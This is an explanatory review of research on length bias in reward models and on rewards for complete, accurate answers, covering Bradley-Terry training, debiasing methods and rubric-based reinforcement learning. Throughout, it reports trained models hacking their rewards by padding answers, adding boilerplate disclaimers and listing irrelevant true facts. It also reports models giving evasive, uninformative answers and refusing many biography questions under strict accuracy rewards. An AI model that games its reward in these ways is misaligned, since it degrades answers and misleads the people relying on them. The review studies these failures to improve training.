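Developers use reward models because people can't score every answer a language model writes during training. If the preferred answers in its training pairs tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the reward, instead of the next word. It scores each answer separately. The Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the rewards r of answers A and B into a prediction:

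> P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The model's prediction of which answer the judge will choose depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective as minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. For a two-point lead, the loss is 0.13 if the judge agreed and 2.13 if the judge chose the other answer, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

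The formula does not include the judge's reasons for choosing an answer. Suppose the judge preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, the longer answer always had 100 extra words, and the model has learned nothing else about quality. The training loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60 per cent preference for the longer answer. To predict this, the model must score the longer answer log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher, which is about 0.004 points per extra word.

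For pairs like those in the training set, it is reasonable to predict that the judge will prefer the longer answer. But if the reward keeps rising with length at the same rate, 500 words of padding add two points, and the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that the judge will prefer the padded answer, even though the judge only mildly favoured longer answers and never saw one padded like that.

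### Early experiments with WebGPT

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this happens in practice. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains long answers to factual questions that people compared. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a prompted model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

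| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average reward by 0.82 points and lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens to compare answers of similar length. Within a band, the reward had risen by only 0.02 points, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. In a second run, which kept the model closer to its starting point,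 15 per cent of the gain was not due to length.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for coming close to 156 tokens. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers trained on the learned reward. Length alone does not explain this preference, because the answers trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model could gain length only by becoming more descriptive. The judges chose between answers without checking facts, so it is not known whether the extra description was true.

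Singhal and colleagues then balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won as often as they lost at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing. When they tracked the reward models' confidence in each training pair, they found that the models had learned little about most pairs. Where a model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

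In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together and combined their scores. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million and received deliberately garbled input, so that it would learn simple patterns such as length while the main model learned the rest. They then discarded the small model. In one of their tests, training on the main model's rewards produced answers 15 per cent shorter than training on an ordinary reward model's. People also preferred the method's answers to those from ordinary training, by 57 to 43. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three versions they tried but didn't disappear.

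### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some may have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Llama model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length without changing the result. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the original correct ones 171 and the longer versions 477.

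Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with each of the two correct ones. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
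| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, performed at chance when the two solutions were about the same length. It did well in the second comparison only because the correct solution was the longer one. The test included no long incorrect solutions, but DeBERTa would probably have scored those higher too.

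The four newer models did the opposite, choosing a correct solution over a short wrong one less often when the correct one was verbose than when it was concise. The drop was between 7.5 and 25 percentage points, though all four still chose the verbose correct solution in more than half of the pairs. Some of the drop may be justified, since the Llama model could have introduced mistakes while rewriting. Such mistakes are less likely to explain why the drop was more than three times as large for AllenAI's model as for Skywork-Llama-8B, which judged the same solutions.

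A simple correlation would not have shown this penalty. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the same four models gave higher rewards to longer responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer responses in that test may often be better, or the models may treat length differently in mathematics.

### Taking length out of the activations

Before a reward model produces its final number, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers called activations. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for the verbose correct solutions, did the same for the concise ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction, p, that runs from concise to verbose. For any new answer with activations h, they removed the part of h that lies along p:

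> corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction of p. With only two activations, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the corrected h is (0, 4).

The reward is usually a weighted sum of the activations, so this step removes the length direction's contribution, whether positive or negative. That is why the same correction could reduce both DeBERTa's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' bias against them. The gap between the two comparisons shrank from 34 points to 1 for DeBERTa and from 25 to 6 for AllenAI's model. For Skywork-Llama-8B it shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5, which could be chance. DeBERTa ended up slightly below 50 per cent in both comparisons, because removing its reliance on length did not make it better at judging mathematics.

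Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues consider this acceptable because any loss was reliably smaller than five points, but the scores of the benchmark's top five models also span only about five points.

In a more realistic test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a new problem. The correction raised the average accuracy of those picks from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models' accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less. Even before the correction, their rewards hardly varied with length among these solutions, so the penalty may matter mainly when an answer is much longer than usual.

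School mathematics suits this kind of test because each problem has one result to check, and more explanation can't make a correct solution more correct. But more text can make a factual answer more complete, as it did for the long correct answer about the seasons. To correct a reward model's length bias on factual answers, a researcher would therefore need to find p from pairs of answers that state the same facts at different lengths.

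Fein and colleagues used a looser contrast for the general requests in AlpacaEval, comparing the two longest of 64 responses with the two shortest. These probably differed in content as well as wording, so the resulting direction could reflect completeness as well as length. The percentages from GSM8K don't apply to factual answers, but the method of varying length while holding correctness fixed does, and a reward model could be biased against length there too.

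### How other corrections work

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character or word. This assumes that each extra character or word affects the reward equally. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. They then trained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternated between training the two models so that the fitted curve kept up with changes in the reward model.

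Wang and colleagues sorted answers into bins by length and added a training penalty for differences in how rewards were distributed across bins. In a second version, they applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This allows longer answers to have a higher average reward if they win more often because they are better, as long as rewards within each group are similar across lengths. A stronger penalty led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher. The tests on length measured that ranking and win rates, so they don't show whether the model became better at recognising true answers.

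Correcting length bias doesn't always require retraining the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) looks for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with length or with four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method sets each of these neurons to its median activity. This changes fewer than 2 per cent of the model's neurons.

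Both teams split their test pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer or shorter one. The Qwen and Gemma models were tested on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and FsfairX on pairs from RewardBench, so the figures are comparable only within each model.

| Reward model | Correction | Accuracy when the longer answer is preferred | Accuracy when the shorter answer is preferred | Accuracy on all pairs |
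| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
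| FsfairX | Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

The fitted curve nearly equalised Gemma's accuracy on the two kinds of pair, but lowered it by almost 12 points where the longer answer was preferred. Shinoda and colleagues present their method as avoiding that trade-off. It did for FsfairX, but mostly because it changed very little, with gains of about a tenth of a point on each kind of pair. The plain length penalty lost 1.7 points on one kind, gained 7.2 on the other and finished three points ahead overall.

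### When a correction removes too much

Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred shows that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut, because ranking answers purely by length would give 100 per cent accuracy on those pairs. The drop could also mean that the model no longer gives credit for content that made the longer answer better, and splitting accuracy by length doesn't show which explanation is correct.

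Suppose a reward model measures completeness perfectly and gives the short answer about the seasons 3 points, the long correct answer 5 and the flawed answer 3. Suppose also that completeness in the training data rises by one point for every 18 extra words, as it does between the two correct answers. A correction that removes all correlation with length would subtract two points from each of the 60-word answers. The two correct answers would then tie at 3, and the flawed one would get 1. The model would still penalize the flawed answer for being longer without saying more, but it would no longer reward the long correct answer for its greater completeness.

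A better target is for length to make no difference to the reward when the content is the same, which is in line with Hu and colleagues' distinction between information mass and desirability. Fein and colleagues also say that they aren't aiming for rewards that ignore length everywhere. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, whose method aims for zero correlation between length and reward, acknowledge that this may not match what people want. They note that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for a long answer. They also describe a method by Bu and colleagues that adjusts the reward according to the request.

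Shinoda and colleagues' comparisons include a clear case of overcorrection. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, has an easy part in which the better response has the more elaborate style and a hard part in which the worse one does. Huang and colleagues' method estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts that effect from the score. It cut the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent on the easy part and raised it from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent on the hard part. This reversed the bias but left overall accuracy at 71.3 per cent. With a different reward model, GRM, the same method made accuracy on the two parts nearly equal, at 69.5 and 67.0 per cent.

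Fein and colleagues found another way this method can fail. Across all AlpacaEval requests together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among the 64 responses to a single request, however, the average size was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction. One possible reason is that requests needing long responses also tend to earn higher rewards. A correction fitted to all requests at once would treat that difference as bias and then subtract too much when the reward model compares responses to the same request, which is the comparison that matters for completeness.

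### How little of this evidence concerns facts

Most of these tests don't isolate factual answers. RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning, and the conversations that Zhao, Cai and colleagues used were rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. WebGPT consists of factual questions, but its labels record which answer people preferred, not which was true. Splitting the pairs in RewardBench 2's factuality section by length would be a more direct test, but Fein and colleagues give each model's accuracy only for the whole benchmark.

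The most direct example is a single pair of answers about why leaves change colour, which Shinoda and colleagues use as an illustration. One answer is short and correct. The other is longer, with bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red and purple. FsfairX scored the invented explanation slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one. After the neuron correction, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.0625 compared with −3.1250.

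By the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted preference for the false answer fell only from 50.4 to 48.4 per cent, so the reward model hardly distinguished between the two answers before or after the correction. The answers also differ in formatting, so length may not explain the model's initial slight preference for the false one.

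## Training models to give complete answers

A reward model trained on people's overall preferences can favour long answers without anyone intending it. Developers can instead decide which qualities they want and reward each one directly. But training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including shortcuts. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

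### Relevance, accuracy and completeness as separate rewards

An early experiment used a separate reward for completeness. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, T5-large, to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages that contained the relevant information. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and answers that left something out. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of fault.

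The relevance model gave each part of a sentence +1 or −1, and the accuracy model did the same for each whole sentence. The completeness model gave the whole answer one score at the end. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. A true sentence with one part therefore earned 0.8 points if relevant and 0.2 if irrelevant, not counting any effect on the completeness score. A relevant but false one lost 0.2.

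Wu and colleagues then removed each reward in turn. The table gives the reward models' own scores for the resulting answers.

| Rewards used | Relevant parts | Accurate sentences | Completeness score | Length compared with all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 5% shorter |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | – |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 76% longer |
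| No accuracy reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 23% shorter |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 8% shorter |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Its completeness score was by far the highest, but only a quarter of what it wrote was relevant. Without the accuracy reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Removing the completeness reward did much less damage. The answers were concise and accurate but left out some relevant information.

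These reward models made many mistakes, and the completeness model picked the more complete answer in only 71 per cent of test pairs. But annotators who compared 200 answers also found an improvement, judging answers from the model trained on all three rewards more complete than those from a model trained on ordinary preferences in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent, with no difference in the rest. The three-reward model's answers were only about 5 per cent longer than before reinforcement learning, so added length can't explain much of the gain.

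When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers grew by 46 per cent and the share of accurate sentences rose from 76 to 86 per cent, but relevance fell from 64 to 43 per cent. By contrast, GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they got longer, but GPT-4o was writing from memory, while T5 could copy more true sentences from its passages.

### Rewarding accuracy can shorten answers

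A model that writes from memory can raise its accuracy by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this with a reward that has three parts:

> reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of claims that VeriScore finds support for, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a model grader prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively.

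If λ is zero and W doesn't change, adding a claim raises the expected reward when the claim's chance of being true is above F/(T + 1). For an answer with 20 true claims out of 25, this threshold is 20/26, or 0.77. If λ is 0.1, adding a true claim also earns 0.1 × log(22/21), or about 0.005 points, which lowers the threshold to 0.68.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives very short answers a lower score. One true claim on its own scores 0.5, and nine true claims score 0.9.

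Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two steps. First, they had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Across six sets of questions, this raised precision from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent but cut the number of true claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Second, they trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question.

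After Chen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on precision alone, its average answer had 30.0 true claims, up from 23.5 for the original model, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. This result doesn't support their warning that rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter and less detailed answers.

A stricter reward made answers shorter. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer one point if every claim in it was supported and zero otherwise. They deducted up to 0.2 points for thin answers and another 0.2 for faults such as garbled text.

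Suppose each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. An answer with 20 claims then has a 36 per cent chance of earning the point, and an answer with five has a 77 per cent chance. Even after the full deduction for thinness, the short answer averages 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the long one.

Wang and colleagues trained two models, and both learned to write fewer claims. The table shows the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were true, before and after training.

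| Model and question set | True claims, before | True claims, after | False claims, before | False claims, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-7B, answers from a document | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, general topics | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, answers from a document | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
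| Qwen3-4B, general topics | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The number of false claims fell sharply in all six rows, but the number of true claims also fell in five of them. True claims fell by the largest proportion on questions where the model had a document to answer from. The model still had facts available there, so the reward had probably made it too cautious. Wang and colleagues call the brief, uninformative answers an evasive strategy and a form of reward hacking.

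Qwen's biographies were an exception, with more true claims and far fewer false ones. Part of the change came from refusals. Wang and colleagues found that the trained model declined about 30 per cent of the biography questions, and their strictest accuracy measure counts a refusal as correct. A refusal may well be better than an invented biography, but it gives the reader no information about the person.

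### Paying for detail

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to get the detail back. One rewarded an answer if a model grader, told to ignore accuracy, rated it more informative than the original model's answer. This hardly increased the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader still chose the shorter answers because the original model's answers contained so many errors.

The other reward counted true and false claims equally and increased as the total approached the number of claims in the original model's answer. Answers got longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of those tested on all three question sets.

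The detail term in Chen and colleagues' reward counts only true claims, so false claims can't raise it, but irrelevant true ones can. In an early experiment, their model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

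Chen and colleagues tested different combinations of the three terms. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Llama.

| Reward | λ | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
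| Precision and relevance | 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision produced more true claims but the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues found that the answers included general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50 per cent, but at λ = 0.1 GPT-4o again chose the model's answers less than half the time, even though they contained 88 per cent more true claims than the original model's and fewer unsupported ones.

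The drop to 36.9 per cent is surprisingly large for such a small weight. At λ = 0.01, the break-even chance in the earlier example falls only from 0.77 to 0.76, and going from 30 to 38 true claims adds 0.002 points to the reward. Some of the difference between the two runs may therefore be random. The runs with all three terms fit the incentives better, since the one at λ = 0.1 had 11 more true claims than the one at λ = 0.01.

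Counting true claims rewarded the facts about immigration law. A list of what the answer should contain would have excluded them.

### Training on lists of required content

Rubric coverage scores an answer against a list of criteria, so facts about the wrong subject earn nothing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used rubric coverage as the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions from RubricHub. Each question had about 26 criteria, and most of the weight was on criteria that require the answer to include something.

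They first checked whether the grader applied the criteria correctly. One medical run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the criteria that each grader had newly marked as satisfied since the previous checkpoint. All three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the weak grader's new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. For the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

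The false credits fell into three groups of similar size: the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer did not state, or accepted a related topic instead of the exact claim. Longer answers offer more chances for false matches, and the answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the stronger one.

Results on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, confirmed that some of the extra credit was unearned. Training with the weak grader raised the model's score from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, but the score then slipped to 0.277 while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

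The stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 prompts from the original medical model and the one trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

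| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel found the answers more complete even without the rubrics. The model had also learned to add text that criteria often ask for. For criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, the share of weight satisfied rose from 25.6 per cent before training to 60.4 per cent afterwards, the largest gain of any category. For criteria that ask for a specific statement of fact, it rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

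On HealthBench prompts, the same model's answers grew to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's better balance between criteria that require content and criteria that forbid it. But the training was the same, and the graders who gave these ratings never saw the criteria, so the smaller growth in length seems a more likely explanation.

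The model couldn't see the criteria while it answered, which gave it a reason to include anything that might be on the list. To test how much this mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the prompt, and the original model's score on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the criteria, the score never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak grader. A criterion often states the required fact, so the model could copy it, and the higher score doesn't show that the model already knew everything. Still, an incomplete answer may omit a fact because the model couldn't tell that anyone wanted it.

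### Making unnecessary sentences costly

Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on medical questions from RubricHub and got even longer answers. One person asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The model trained on coverage gave a reasonable answer and signed off with "Stay well!", but then added a note on emergencies, a "detailed" version, a section on specific medicines and another on medication guidance. It recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times. Under a coverage reward, each addition could satisfy another criterion with little or no penalty.

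Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, but this barely helped. Each rubric had so many other criteria that failing these two may have lowered an answer's score only slightly. The correctness criterion is also yes-or-no, so false claims after the first don't lower the score further.

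Their method, FORK, applies both tests to every sentence. A model grader first decides which sentences contribute to which criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that contribute to it:

> credit of sentence i = sum over all criteria j of m<sub>ji</sub> / K<sub>j</sub>

Here m<sub>ji</sub> is 1 if sentence i contributes to criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and K<sub>j</sub> is the number of sentences that contribute to criterion j. If an answer recommends the same medicine in four sentences, each gets a quarter of a point from that criterion. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences whose credit reaches it count as necessary. A separate check decides whether each sentence is correct. Precision and the final reward are

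> precision P = sentences that are both necessary and correct / all sentences
>
> F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where R is rubric coverage, which Ryu and colleagues call recall. As in the TREC formula, a higher β gives recall more weight.

The answers about the seasons show the difference. With the teacher's five points as criteria and a threshold of half a point, the three answers score as follows at β = 1.

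| Answer | Recall | Precision | F₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, correct | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Long, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long, flawed | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Coverage alone doesn't distinguish the short answer from the flawed one. FORK scores the flawed one lower because only one of its four sentences is both necessary and correct. The long correct answer still scores higher than the short one, so the reward doesn't penalize length that adds required content. It also doesn't penalize the distances in miles, because they are in the same sentence as a point the teacher wanted.

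The next table has the results on medical questions. GPT-5.4 measured recall and precision. It also compared the answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric. The lengths must be in characters, since the model could write at most 2,000 tokens.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate against the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
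| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | about 4,400 | – |

The abstract of the FORK paper gives the increase in win rate over the standard coverage reward as 10.6 to 68.0 per cent, but the 10.6 per cent is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, an earlier method that keeps adding criteria during training. The standard reward's win rate was 3.1 per cent, so the improvement over it was larger than reported in the abstract. However, the model with the 68.0 per cent win rate had slightly lower recall than the model trained with the standard reward. Recall was equal only at β = 1.25, where answers were about half as long as under the standard reward.

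An unnecessary true sentence lowers this kind of precision as much as a false one, so the fall from 46.6 to 25.5 per cent doesn't mean that the share of false sentences rose by 21 points. GPT-5.4's separate ratings on a 7-point scale suggest that both faults increased. Factual correctness fell from 4.90 to 3.77 and conciseness from 5.58 to 1.14.

The longer answers did contain more useful text. Assuming sentences were about equally long, the standard reward doubled the amount of necessary and correct text, from about 1,100 characters to 2,300, while the remaining text grew from about 1,300 characters to 6,900. FORK at β = 1 produced about 1,900 characters of necessary and correct text and only 1,700 of other text. GPT-5.4 also rated FORK's answers as more complete than those produced by training on coverage (5.73 compared with 5.34), even though FORK's answers satisfied slightly fewer criteria.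 Perhaps important points were easier to find with less repetition around them.

The effects were smaller on science questions. Standard coverage training raised answer length from 2,673 to 4,453 and lowered precision from 41.8 to 33.5 per cent. FORK raised precision to 45.1 per cent and raised recall almost as much as the standard reward did. On ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, the standard reward raised recall from 48.3 to 64.4 per cent, while FORK raised it to 58.9 per cent. Ryu and colleagues describe these levels as similar, but the gain with FORK was about a third smaller.

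Deciding what is necessary is the weakest step. The training grader's judgements of necessity correlated only moderately with those of three stronger models, at 0.53, compared with 0.70 for correctness. Ryu and colleagues also deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those that FORK had marked as unnecessary. Recall barely changed until they had removed 40 per cent of the sentences. FORK had marked 51 per cent as unnecessary, so the answers probably needed some of the sentences it marked.

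Raising the weight on recall from β = 1.25 to β = 2 lowered precision to 43.6 per cent without increasing recall. Using a simple average of precision and recall gave precision of 55.3 per cent but recall of only 26.2 per cent, because a model could make up for missing content by being precise.

### General criteria instead of lists of facts

A developer could also avoid rewarding long lists of facts by changing the criteria. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped the physicians' criteria for one part of HealthBench by the principle behind them. For example, they combined a criterion about preserving a patient's details with one about not inventing laboratory results, since both require the model to stay faithful to the evidence. This produced 29 general criteria, and a model selects the ones that apply to each question.

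The reward is the average score over the selected criteria. Satisfying a desirable criterion adds one point, and doing something an undesirable criterion describes subtracts one. An invented laboratory result can therefore cancel out the credit for one good quality.

Such a reward could lead to shorter answers than a hidden list of facts would. The model sees the selected criteria while it answers, so it has less need to guess what the grader will check. A model also doesn't need extra sentences to stay faithful to a laboratory report, and can sometimes do this best by leaving out a doubtful sentence.

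The same generality makes these criteria a weak measure of completeness. A criterion about faithfulness doesn't measure whether an answer mentioned the one drug interaction that mattered for a patient. Yang and colleagues therefore tested their models against the original, specific criteria. They report that their models were competitive with models trained on the specific criteria, and that the rewards cost much less to write.

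### Who decides which answer is better

The claim that coverage training makes answers worse overall rests mostly on the judgement of other language models, and the instructions given to those models influence the result. Mahmoud and colleagues told their panel of models to count false claims and to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it partly determines in advance how the panel weighs completeness against accuracy.

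The prompt's scale for factual correctness also counts errors regardless of how many claims an answer makes. Answers with one or two minor errors get a 5, those with three or four get a 3, and those with five or more get a 1. An answer with 20 claims and two errors would get a 5, while one with 50 claims and five errors would get a 1, although a tenth of the claims are false in both.

Something similar seems to have happened during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages. Answers that satisfied more of the criteria that require content tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the correlation with the share of claims that were false was almost exactly zero. The lower correctness ratings may therefore come largely from longer answers containing more claims, and so more errors. A patient who acts on one of those errors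 is still worse off, but the model's individual claims hadn't necessarily become less reliable.

Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt for their main comparison, then repeated the comparison with a different one. FORK at β = 1 won 68.0 per cent of comparisons with the first prompt and 84.8 per cent with the second. A variant of FORK that generated its precision criteria before training went from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent. The answers were the same both times, so the change of prompt caused the difference. Ryu and colleagues left the models trained only on coverage out of the second comparison because they had done so badly in the first, so it is unknown whether their win rates would also have risen.

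A model grader can also rate the less accurate answer higher. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from QwQ 32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with answers from Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ's factual precision was lower, at 38.3 per cent compared with 51.4, and its answers contained only a quarter more true claims. GPT-4o still chose QwQ's answers 68 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues had prompted it to judge which answer followed the instructions better, without giving it VeriScore's search results to check the facts. They used the same grader and prompt to calculate win rates when they tested their reward, so those win rates are better evidence of relevance than of accuracy.

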